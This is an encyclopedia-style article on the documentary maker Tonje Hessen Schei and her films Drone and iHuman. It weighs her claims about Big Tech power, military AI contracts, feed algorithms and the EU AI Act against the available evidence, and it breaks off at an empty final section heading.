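# Tonje Hessen Schei on AI, the concentration of power and regulation

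## From a film about drones to a film about AI

Tonje Hessen Schei (born 1971) is a Norwegian documentary director whose film *iHuman* (2019) is about artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies and governments that control it. In interviews and festival talks between 2019 and 2021, she argued that a few technology companies and rival states were developing AI without democratic oversight, and she called for international law and public debate. Schei, who is neither an engineer nor a lawyer, came to the subject through an earlier film about American drone strikes in Pakistan. Her comments on drones already contained the outline of her later argument about AI.

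Artificial intelligence means computer systems that perform tasks for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a text. Most current systems learn from large collections of examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn an input into a result, such as using a person's viewing history to guess what they will watch next. Schei mostly uses the word for systems that track people and sort them into categories. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack.

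### The films before *iHuman*

According to Oslo Pix's festival biography, *Tonje Hessen Schei*, Schei studied social anthropology in Norway and film production at the University of Texas in Austin, and she has worked on independent documentaries since 1996. *Independent Intervention* (2006) is about American media coverage of the Iraq war and the independent journalists who set out to correct it. *Play Again* (2010) is about children who grow up in front of screens. In *iHuman*, a review of Schei's later film of the same name, Taylor (2020) recalls *Play Again* as a study of how the natural environment helps children develop.

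*Drone*, which first aired on European television in April 2014, grew out of *Play Again*, Schei's film about children. Its producer, Jonathan Borge Lie, said in Barbara Majsa's *Innocent People Died on a Regular Basis and Nobody Seemed to Care*, an interview from about 2016, that Schei was still working on *Play Again* when she heard of someone whom the American military had recruited at a gaming event to fly drones. In Democracy Now!'s *Former Drone Operators Reveal Air Force Plays Key Role*, a broadcast from April 2014, Schei said that the recruit was a young man who had dropped out of school and joined the Army, which soon made him a drone pilot, and that at 19 he was instructing other pilots. She was concerned by how closely the equipment and the recruiting resembled a game, though she did not think that drone pilots believed they were playing one.

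The drones in the film are unmanned aircraft flown by crews on the ground, in this case in Nevada. A pilot steers while a sensor operator beside them keeps the cameras, and where necessary a targeting laser, on the target, as Airwars' *An interview with the makers of new drone documentary* (2014) explained. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the American foreign intelligence service, used such aircraft for a secret campaign of killing in Pakistan, with which the United States was not officially at war. Two former Air Force drone operators, Brandon Bryant and Michael Haas, told Schei that a regular Air Force unit, the 17th Reconnaissance Squadron, was doing the CIA's flying. Chris Woods, a reporter who appears in the film, told Democracy Now! that this mattered because military personnel were taking orders to kill from a civilian agency, and nobody outside could say where the chain of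 command ran. Woods put the dead in Pakistan at more than 2,500, perhaps 400 of them civilians.

Schei told a London audience "I'm not anti-drone", but she objected to the CIA killing thousands of people with drones outside declared war zones and warned that other states would follow the American precedent (Frontline Club, *Drones and the ‘War on Terror’*). Six years after *Drone* first aired, she said nearly the same about AI, telling the Hungarian magazine *Mandiner* that she was not against it but was worried about "the people and the powers behind AI" (Sándor 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and a New World Order*). That phrase is probably the best description of the interest that links her films. *Independent Intervention* has little to do with machines, but like the later films, it is about who holds power over other people and who can call them to account. Technology becomes part of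 that question from *Play Again* onwards, and in *Drone* the two are hard to separate.

### Why she turned to AI

Schei has given two accounts of the step from drones to AI, about fourteen months apart. She told Sándor in February 2020 that the idea for *iHuman* came from working on *Drone*, when she realised that AI was changing not only warfare but also everyday life, whole societies and the future. She said she made the film because this change was happening fast and "without us having a political debate" about the ethical problems.

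She gave the second account in April 2021, during a discussion at the Data Science & Law Forum, which Microsoft organises. She again said that she got the idea while working on *Drone*. This time she singled out autonomous weapons, saying that one of the things that "really terrified" her was to see them "coming up in the pipeline".

The two accounts agree on when the idea came and which film it came from, and they don't contradict each other, but they differ in emphasis. In the first, Schei gives war half a sentence before turning to phones, advertising and the absence of politics. In the second, war is the whole explanation. Some of this difference may come from Microsoft, whose written summary uses her remark as an example of military use under a point about the risks of AI. The phrase "one of the things" also leaves room for other reasons, and she may have gone on to say what she had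 told *Mandiner*.

Both accounts are also recollections from five or more years after the event, and film-makers tend to tidy up the story of how one project led to the next. These accounts can be checked against earlier interviews. In December 2014, Schei told the Airwars podcast that drone strikes were "just the beginning of this new kind of warfare" and that one could only guess at what was coming. Four months later, in *Do drones violate human rights?* (Neish, 2015), she was more definite. She said everything was becoming more autonomous, spoke of "robots that decide who, where and when to kill", and asked how anyone could program ethics into them. This is the fear she described at the Microsoft forum, and she had expressed it four and a half years before *iHuman* came out.

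There is less evidence for the other half of the *Mandiner* account. In her published answers to Neish, Democracy Now! and the Frontline Club, Schei does not bring up AI in phones, news feeds or job applications. This is weak evidence, because the interviewers were asking about a film on drones, but it suggests that she was concerned with autonomous weapons first and that her concern with daily life grew as she worked on the new film. A remark she made at the Amsterdam festival also suggests this. Business Doc Europe's *From Moscow to Amsterdam for AI* reported her saying that the most surprising part of making *iHuman* had been the "extreme power of the big tech companies", which she could hardly have said if that power had been her starting point.

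The two films are perhaps more closely connected than Schei has said. The drones in *Drone* are not autonomous weapons in the sense given above, because a crew flies each one and people give the order to fire. But she told Neish that the CIA's methods of targeting could get a civilian killed for showing "similar patterns as a terrorist". People were choosing targets by matching someone's recorded behaviour to a profile, at times without knowing who the person was. Companies and police forces that use algorithms to sort people by their data do something similar, though they do it to far more people and the stakes in each case are far lower. Schei may have meant this when she spoke of realising that the technology was also changing everyday life, but she does not draw the comparison herself.

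Her producer, Lie, saw more of a break between the two films. When asked whether the team planned another film on the subject of *Drone*, Lie told Majsa that they were done with the topic and moving forward, and named *iHuman*, already in development, as the next film.

### How she made *iHuman*

Schei spent nearly five years on *iHuman*. Oslo Big Data Day's *Tonje Hessen Schei*, a notice for a talk she was to give, mentions "5 years with unique access" to leading figures in the AI industry in the United States, Europe and China. That puts the start around the end of 2014, counting back from the premiere, when she was telling interviewers she was alarmed about where drone technology was heading. Lie still described the film as in development in about 2016, so the five years presumably include research and fundraising as well as shooting.

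The people Schei interviewed disagree with one another. The programme entry for *iHuman* at the International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam places the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber at the optimistic end, and the technology journalist Kara Swisher and the human rights lawyer Philip Alston among the more cautious. Schei also spoke to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI; and Jack Poulson, who had left Google and become a whistleblower. As with Bryant and Haas in *Drone*, she relied on people who knew an institution from the inside. An animated figure by Theodor Groeneboom appears between the interviews. It is an abstract shape that stands for AI and grows more independent as the film goes on.

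Accounts differ on how balanced the film is. Schei told the audience at the Microsoft forum that "things rarely are black or white", and Microsoft's summary contrasts her approach with that of doomsday films such as *The Terminator*. Cinephil's *iHUMAN*, the sales agent's publicity for the film, describes it as a "political thriller" and quotes a *Guardian* critic who called it an "apocalyptic package". Taylor thought the film showed the benefits of AI but emphasized its dangers.

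*iHuman* premiered at IDFA on 23 November 2019. According to a *Variety* report quoted by Cinephil, more than 700 people attended a screening at ten the next morning, a Sunday. After a screening that day, Edward Snowden, who had exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, joined Schei by Skype from Moscow. Poulson, the investigative journalist Lee Fang and the lawyer Ben Wizner also took part. Business Doc Europe's *CPH:DOX. What Ed said* reported that Snowden commented on the film again in March 2020 at the CPH:DOX festival in Copenhagen, this time in conversation with the Danish journalist Henrik Moltke.

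### What remains of her words

Schei talked about *iHuman* in public for roughly two years, often at events with little written record. Her first known interview from this period is Cineuropa's *We have a technology here revolutionising our world* (2019), a video from the film market at Cannes, half a year before the premiere. She later discussed the film with Paul Nemitz of the European Commission, Julie Brill of Microsoft and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, at an event hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *iHuman* presents the event. Nordic Culture Point's *Interview with the director of iHuman* advertised her 2021 interview with the journalist Anna Cadia for the World Village Festival in Helsinki. Business Doc Europe, a trade news site for documentary film, had already published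 an interview with her from IDFA.

| Date | Occasion | What there is of her own words |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | Film market, Cannes | Video; one sentence in print from Cineuropa |
| November 2019 | Interview at IDFA | Printed quotations in Business Doc Europe |
| 24 November 2019 | Discussion with Snowden at IDFA | One printed quotation in Business Doc Europe |
| 12 February 2020 | Interview for *Mandiner* | Questions and answers at length, by Sándor |
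| Date not given | Debate on *iHuman* | Video on offer from the OECD; no transcript known |
| April 2021 | Data Science & Law Forum | Quotations chosen by Microsoft; podcast audio |
| 2021 | World Village Festival, Helsinki | Announcement by Nordic Culture Point; no transcript known |
| November 2024 | Film-industry conference, Oslo | No text or recording known |

The *Mandiner* interview is the best source for her views because she has room there to explain herself. Lénárd Sándor, a researcher at a public university in Budapest, calls the film "superb" in his first question and never presses her on a claim, so the interview doesn't show how she would have defended her views. Some of what she says is also second-hand. For example, she credits an expert in the film with the forecast that AI will take over 10 million American jobs.

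Microsoft's text needs more careful reading because the company organised the forum, two of its executives took part in the conversation with her, and it condensed the discussion into five "key takeaways". In the text, Schei seems hopeful and speaks kindly of people who work at big technology corporations. Her criticism of those corporations, which takes up much of the *Mandiner* interview, is missing. Perhaps she was being polite to her hosts, or perhaps an editor preferred the friendlier passages. Comparing the text with the podcast would settle this. Until someone does, the text is good evidence that she said the sentences in quotation marks, but its omissions don't reliably show what she left unsaid.

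The two reports in Business Doc Europe are short, but the site had no obvious stake in how Schei came across, and they show her at her bluntest, in the week of the premiere. The sentence from Cannes is of little use because the "technology here revolutionising our world" may not be AI. According to Cineuropa, she was talking about technologies that had helped to shape her own work.

Announcements create a different problem, because their wording is easily mistaken for Schei's own. The notice for the Helsinki interview refers to the "power concentration" of a multi-billion-dollar AI industry. This may well be her opinion, but almost the same phrase appears in the British Council film catalogue's synopsis of *iHuman*, and it is publicity copy that was circulated with the film. Two other sources record her appearances but don't quote her. The UN Forum on Business and Human Rights' *Tonje Hessen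 Schei* lists her as a speaker on 25 November 2019, the day after the discussion with Snowden, and DocHouse records an online conversation with the journalist Timothy Revell.

The printed record is all in English, but there may be Norwegian interviews about *iHuman* in which she says more, or says it differently, since Cinephil lists *Aftenposten*, *VG* and *Dagbladet* among the newspapers that have featured her. Her next film as director, *Praying for Armageddon* (2023), was about evangelical Christianity in American politics, and all her known statements on AI date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It is not known whether she has changed her mind since then.

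## Who controls AI, in Schei's account

Schei told Sándor that people live among devices, such as phones and computers, that register what they say and do, and that companies track, analyse and sort everything they do online. She calls this a new "Algorithmic World Order", in which people are "constantly under the watch of algorithms". When Sándor asked how the new order would differ from the present one, Schei answered that technology giants now had "almost an unlimited power" and reached billions of people. So she uses the phrase for both the daily tracking and the power it gives the companies that do it.

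Schei's argument about money draws on surveillance capitalism, a term that the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff made famous in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In Zuboff's account, a company offers a free service and records far more about its users than it needs to run that service. It uses the extra data to predict what they will do, and it sells advertisers the benefit of those predictions. Accurate predictions are worth more, so the company has a reason to steer people's behaviour as well as watch it. Schei's version is looser. She says the tracking mostly serves personalised advertising, and that companies keep people in echo chambers, where they mostly see views they already hold, because time spent there earns money.

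Schei argues that a few companies, above all Google and Facebook, control most of what people know about the world. If they can arrange information to sell things, she says, they can also use it to control how people think and feel. She sees this as a threat to democracy. She also says the same companies lobby governments and, to grow, work with armed forces and surveillance agencies. In American disclosure filings, Google reported spending more than $21 million on federal lobbying in 2018, and Facebook reported nearly $17 million in 2019.

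Schei told Sándor that these companies can operate as a "multinational mafia" because nobody oversees them. She used the comparison again in October 2021, telling the Indian *Free Press Journal* in Bhargav's *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to democracy* (2021) that a tech elite was operating "like a Mafia with unlimited money". Each time she cites wealth, secrecy, a lack of accountability and the absence of international rules, but she doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. The metaphor is slightly odd, because a mafia breaks the law and she is complaining that hardly any law applies to these companies. She makes the point better when she asks Bhargav how much power and influence a private corporation should have.

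Much of this vocabulary comes from the film. In Piroddi's *iHuman (2019)*, an unofficial transcript that doesn't name the speakers, one speaker tells viewers that they are "always under the watch of algorithms". Another predicts that AI will "amplify the desires and goals of whoever controls it", which is close to what Schei told Sándor, and a third describes corporations with more power than entire countries. Schei may have learned these ideas from her interviewees or chosen interviewees who already shared hers. Either way, she and her film count as one source when they agree. Cinemabang's reviewer found the film one-sided and thought that its closing caption, which reports that Google and Facebook refused to comment, only reinforced this. The refusal also fits Schei's complaint about secrecy, though it left her without an answer from the companies she was accusing.

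### The people in charge and the race with China

Schei also criticises the individuals who lead AI companies. In the week of the premiere, she told Business Doc Europe that the world's power brokers in AI were "a very few, very young, extremely rich white men". She added that the young men who program AI have spent most of their lives in front of screens and so have a narrow view of the world. Business Doc Europe reported that, at the discussion with Snowden, she said it was "astounding" to see a few such men make decisions that affect most of humanity. She told Bhargav about rich young computer scientists in San Francisco who looked forward to AI taking their jobs, because they would then have an eternal vacation.

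The part about men has good support. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019) reported that women made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google. "White" and "very young" fit less well. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, was born in India and was 47 at the time, and Schei's film includes developers in China, one of whom describes a facial-recognition platform as the world's biggest. Narrow experience is also only a partial explanation. If the problem is advertising revenue and missing laws, older and more worldly executives would face the same incentives.

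Schei spoke more kindly of the big technology corporations at the Microsoft forum in April 2021, saying she was optimistic because "a lot of beautiful people" worked in them. She probably hadn't changed her mind, since she could like the staff and still object to the companies' power, and six months later she again compared the tech elite to a mafia.

Schei says these men are part of a race between nations such as the United States and China, in which "ethical considerations" and the benefit to people are not the main priority. One speaker in the film says American forces will ignore any regulation because the Chinese might get ahead, the Chinese will do the same because of the Russians, and so on. Ny Tid, a Norwegian paper, criticized the film for not challenging its experts' constant refrain that nobody can stop this development. The criticism is fair, because viewers who accept the logic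 of the race have little reason to share Schei's belief that "a different digital future is possible".

The film also makes China's side of the race look better funded than it probably was. A speaker puts the Chinese national plan at "at least $150 billion in investments". That figure seems to come from the Chinese government's 2017 plan, which set a target of one trillion yuan, then roughly $150 billion, for the size of the country's core AI industry by 2030, not for state spending. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, provisionally estimated that the Chinese state spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018.

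The companies did not always behave like national champions. Jack Poulson left Google over Dragonfly, a project to build a search engine for China that would have blocked results about human rights and student protests. Google was working on it at about the same time as it was analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. This fits Schei's picture of companies pursuing growth wherever they can find it, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are competing on behalf of their countries in a race between states.

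### Whether Google and Facebook outspend nations

Schei told Sándor that Google and Facebook "use more money in developing AI than entire nations", and that they therefore often have more power. She gave no figures. Neither company published its AI spending, so the closest check is to compare their total research budgets, from their annual reports for 2019, with the sums that governments had announced for AI.

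| Spender | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $26.0 billion | All research and development in 2019 |
| Facebook | $13.6 billion | All research and development in 2019 |
| United States, civilian agencies | $0.97 billion | AI research, budget request for 2020 |
| Germany | €3 billion | National AI strategy, 2019 to 2025 |
| France | €1.5 billion | National AI strategy, 2018 to 2022 |

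The company figures include work that had nothing to do with AI, but the gap is so wide that this matters little. If Alphabet put 4 per cent of its research money into AI, it outspent all American civilian agencies combined. The same share of Facebook's research budget would have exceeded Germany's yearly average. Military funding narrows the gap with the United States. *Use artificial intelligence to create rather than to kill, says AI pioneer* (Abellan Matamoros and O'Hagan, 2019) reports that the Pentagon alone had pledged up to $2 billion for AI research. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of that in one year, an eighth of Alphabet's research budget would have covered both it and the civilian request. Schei was almost certainly right about most nations, and probably right about Google and the United States.

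The conclusion she introduces with "therefore" is weaker. A state can tax a company, fine it or shut it out, regardless of how much either spends on research. When Schei gave the interview, China had blocked both Google's search engine and Facebook for about a decade.

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $205 billion for Alphabet and up to $145 billion for Meta (formerly Facebook). In 2019 the two companies spent about $23.5 billion and $15 billion. Capital spending pays for data centres and equipment, so it isn't comparable with the research budgets in the table, and not all of it is for AI. Still, a ninefold rise in seven years means her claim is much better supported now than when she made it. Her list of companies is more out of date than her point about scale, since OpenAI and Anthropic now build some of the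 leading models.

### "Spying, brainwashing and killing"

In November 2019 Schei told Business Doc Europe that most of the money in the AI industry was going into "spying, brainwashing and killing". She repeated this to Bhargav two years later. The phrase comes from her film. In Piroddi's transcript a speaker says AI is mostly being developed for "killing, spying, and brainwashing", and explains that this means military AI, government surveillance, and an advertising industry that works out which ads to show to whom.

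The speaker is probably Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher best known for the software behind the robot Sophia. A month before the premiere, Goertzel told Abellan Matamoros and O'Hagan much the same thing in milder words, adding that advertising and surveillance were driving more of the research than autonomous weapons were. Schei turned the film's remark about what AI is for into a claim about money, which can be checked against figures. She also left out the explanation, and without it few people will take "brainwashing" to include advertisements for running shoes.

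The best figures from that year don't support her. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) broke down private investment in AI companies by field. Self-driving vehicles received the most, $7.7 billion, or about a tenth of the total. Drug discovery and cancer treatment received $4.7 billion. Facial recognition, the only one of these fields that plainly belongs under spying, received the same amount. Investment was spread so widely that no three uses could have made up most of it.

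This breakdown leaves out the large companies' internal spending, where her case is stronger. Advertising brought in 83 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2019 and more than 98 per cent of Facebook's, so it paid for nearly all of either company's AI research. But an engineer whose salary comes from advertising may be working on translation or a medical scanner. To get to "most of the money", one has to count all advertising as brainwashing and everything that advertising pays for as advertising. Her remark is defensible as a description of who was funding AI, but it is wrong about what the money was used for.

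### Evidence on feeds and persuasion

It is harder to judge from budgets whether companies can control how people think and feel. A speaker in *iHuman* claims, without offering a measurement, that a slight change to Facebook's algorithm could shift the votes of millions. In the discussion with Schei, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, made the point more carefully, though also without a measurement. He said people give off so much data that it becomes easy to combine it and then try to change their beliefs "in a personalized way".

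Since then researchers have tested whether switching the algorithm off changes people's views. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the American election of 2020. For three months some of them saw posts in chronological order while the rest kept the usual feed. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes or in how polarised they were. Meta cooperated in the study. Critics later pointed out that the company had changed its usual feed during the election to reduce misinformation, which may have shrunk the difference between the groups.

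Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, found a reason why switching an algorithm off might reveal so little. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had previously used the other feed, so the experiment tested switches in both directions. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

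This experiment is the best evidence for Schei's claim, though it concerns a platform she seldom mentioned. A company's choice of algorithm changed opinions on current political questions, and the people affected had no say in it. But only some opinions shifted over the seven weeks, and party loyalty did not change, so the experiment is evidence of influence rather than control.

Chatbots have since given companies a more direct way to change minds. Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and compared their opinions before and after. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it in how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the message to the individual did much less, although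 messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were the main concern in the film and for Horvitz. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to discuss politics and were unusually attentive, so the effect in daily life may be smaller.

### Google and the Pentagon

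Schei's claim that technology companies work with the military rests mainly on one case, Project Maven, which the film describes in detail. American drones were recording more video than anyone could watch. A former defence official recalls that three teams of seven people got through 15 per cent of the footage from a single sensor. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Maven to have AI go through the rest, and Google secretly took on part of the work. Google told its employees that the contract was worth at most $9 million, but internal emails showed that it expected as much as $250 million. The software picked out objects in the footage for human analysts, who could then use the results to choose targets. Ny Tid's reviewer went too far in understanding Maven as teaching drones to select human targets themselves.

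When the story came out, employees resigned or signed a petition. The film goes from these protests straight to Google's pursuit of further contracts. Both the film and Schei's description of companies with "no responsibility" leave out important steps Google took. In June 2018, well over a year before the premiere, Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract. Days later it published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would go on working with the armed forces in other areas.

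By 2025 her description fitted better. On 4 February Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. Schei had said in 2019 that such a race between nations would push ethics aside. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Her case against Facebook was weaker in 2019, and the film shows no military contract with the company, but in November 2024 its parent company, Meta, opened its Llama models to American defence and security agencies.

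### Was there really no oversight?

Schei told Sándor in February 2020 that there was "neither oversight nor international regulation of AI". The claim about oversight was wrong. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global turnover. The French regulator used it in January 2019 to fine Google €50 million over how it obtained consent for personalised advertising, the practice Schei describes. Between 2017 and 2019 the European Commission also fined Google about €8.2 billion in three competition cases. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaking its privacy promises.

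It is less clear what the authorities achieved. The French fine equalled about three hours of Alphabet's revenue. The technology writer Parmy Olson, in the BBC's *Parmy Olson, AI expert*, calls even multi-billion-dollar fines "a parking ticket" for companies of this size and says that governments could regulate them properly but don't. Facebook's $5 billion fine was larger relative to its income, at roughly 7 per cent of a year's revenue, but it left the business model intact. The cases are also slow. In February 2019 the German competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining data from its different services without users' consent, and the dispute ended only in October 2024. Like Schei, Giussani thinks that technology companies also influence regulators, and writes in *Toppling the AI Empire*, an interview with the journalist Karen Hao, that Silicon Valley's influence over regulatory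 agendas now rivals that of many states.

Her claim holds up best as a claim about AI itself. In 2019 the authorities could ask whether a company had consent for its data or had abused its market position, but nobody was responsible for asking what it was building, or for whom. The EU has since begun to fill that gap with the AI Act, but Maven shows how large it was. Google's own staff raised the objections, and Google then set the limits on its military work itself. No law required it to keep those limits, and it removed them in 2025.

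## The rules and the public debate she asked for

Google could drop its promise on weapons because it had set that limit itself. Schei wants governments to set such limits. In February 2020 she told Sándor that the world urgently needed an international framework of laws and regulations for the new problems AI brings. Within it, states would agree on a red line between what AI should and should not be used for. She thought this would take "local as well as global cooperation".

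Hessen Schei considers regulation urgent because, she said, lawmakers have already fallen far behind the industry, and the technology keeps moving while people discuss whether AI is good or evil. She also thinks regulating AI will be hard, partly because it affects most of life and partly because states will struggle to agree on where to draw the line.

Three months earlier, in the week of the premiere, she had asked for something stricter, telling Business Doc Europe that people should not build AI into the structures of society "until we have solved the main problems with this technology". She had just described AI that amplifies existing biases when it selects job applicants, decides who gets insurance or predicts crime. She added the justice system when she spoke to Sándor, because she thought people there needed "humane due process" more than efficiency.

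### What she left open

In her remarks, Schei never lists the uses she would forbid. She does not propose a ban on autonomous weapons or predictive policing, although both are obvious candidates and autonomous weapons frightened her a great deal. She also does not say who would enforce the prohibitions, whether a court, a UN agency or national regulators.

It is also unclear how the halt fits with the red line. A halt would stop even acceptable uses until some condition is met, whereas a red line would let them go ahead now. Perhaps she meant a temporary halt for institutions that make decisions about people, and a permanent line for everything else. That would leave room for the medical uses she praises, but she doesn't offer this interpretation herself.

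The condition for ending the halt is also a problem, because someone has to decide when bias counts as solved. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that common tests of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 50 per cent of the people in one group will reoffend and 30 per cent in another. A program catches 70 per cent of the future offenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. The program must then wrongly flag 47 per cent of the harmless people in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. Better predictions would shrink the gap, but as long as the program makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates, it can't make all three rates equal across the groups. If "solved" means passing every reasonable test, Schei's halt might never end. If it means good enough, somebody has to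 set the standard, which is what ordinary regulation already does.

### The facial recognition ban

In the *Mandiner* interview, Schei gave Europe as her one example of good policy. She said it was taking the lead and considering a multi-year ban on facial recognition, until people had worked out how to deal with its problems. Such a ban would be close to the halt she herself demanded, but limited to a single technology.

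The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had considered a temporary ban on facial recognition. In *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, Stolton described a leaked draft of a policy paper that raised the idea of a ban for both public and private users. Stolton noted that a ban could upset Germany's plan to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

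The Commission had dropped the idea of a moratorium on facial recognition by the time Schei's interview appeared in *Mandiner* on 12 February. The moratorium was already missing from a draft dated 21 January, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The Next Web's *Oh great, the EU has ditched its facial recognition ban* (2020) reported on 12 February that the Commission would leave the decision to member states. Schei may have spoken to Sándor before the news got out, and what she said matches the earlier draft.

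The final White Paper followed on 19 February. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Publishes Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) noted that the Commission had dropped the ban "at least for now". AlgorithmWatch's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* pointed out that the remaining condition was that remote identification should serve a "substantial public interest". Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, had said a few days earlier that Europe should pause and work out whether any circumstances justified the technology. But Reich reported in *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition?* that she proposed no EU measure to stop anyone using it in the meantime.

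### What the AI Act forbids

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. At the Microsoft forum that month, Schei said the EU was taking "a pioneering role" with rules that were "very, very much needed". The proposal contained only four bans, on harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and live facial recognition by the police. Slides published by the Council of the EU describe the list as "deliberately narrow" so as not to hinder innovation.

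The list grew as the law went through the EU's institutions. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) gives some of the credit for protecting fundamental rights in that process to data protection authorities and campaign groups such as Access Now. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the result the first law in the world to draw red lines for AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, now counts nine forbidden practices:

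- manipulating or deceiving people in a way that causes significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same result
- scoring people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
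- reading emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as a face, to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people live and at a distance in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions
- generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The exceptions for the police cover finding missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within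 24 hours. Two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These safeguards are serious, but the ban itself is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that it covers only remote, live identification in public places for law enforcement. It does not cover businesses that scan faces to detect crime on their own behalf, or police who search recordings later, though both face the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The draft Schei had in mind would have stopped both public and private users from using the technology for years. The Act's ban covers much less but has no end date.

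The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also allows ordinary targeted advertising, since its preamble treats lawful advertising as a legitimate practice. The law that Schei welcomed therefore does little about two of her biggest worries, autonomous weapons and the business model of the large platforms. It comes closer to addressing her concern about the structures of society.

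### Rules for schools, employers and public services

AI that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place in education counts as high-risk under the Act. Providers may sell it if they control its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and let people oversee it. To combine a halt with permitted uses, Schei would need roughly this arrangement, in which a system must meet certain conditions before it enters service. The dates for applying these rules have been pushed back, however. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

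| Start date | What applies | Date before the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 |
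| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, reports that they had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. This is an example of the gap Schei describes between policymakers and industry, although this time the engineers writing the standards were still working after the lawmakers had finished.

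The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June, EUbusiness reports in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The treatment of existing systems may matter more for Schei's purposes than the delay. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a high-risk hiring or credit system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Schei wanted people to solve the problems before deploying AI, but the amended Act lets providers put many systems into use before the rules apply, and some of those may never have to comply.

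The amendments also strengthened enforcement against the largest companies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, became the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI inside very large platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including policing, borders and the courts. Schei did not say who should enforce the rules, but a central office that can inspect companies such as Google and Meta addresses her complaint better than 27 national regulators would.

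### Who gets a say

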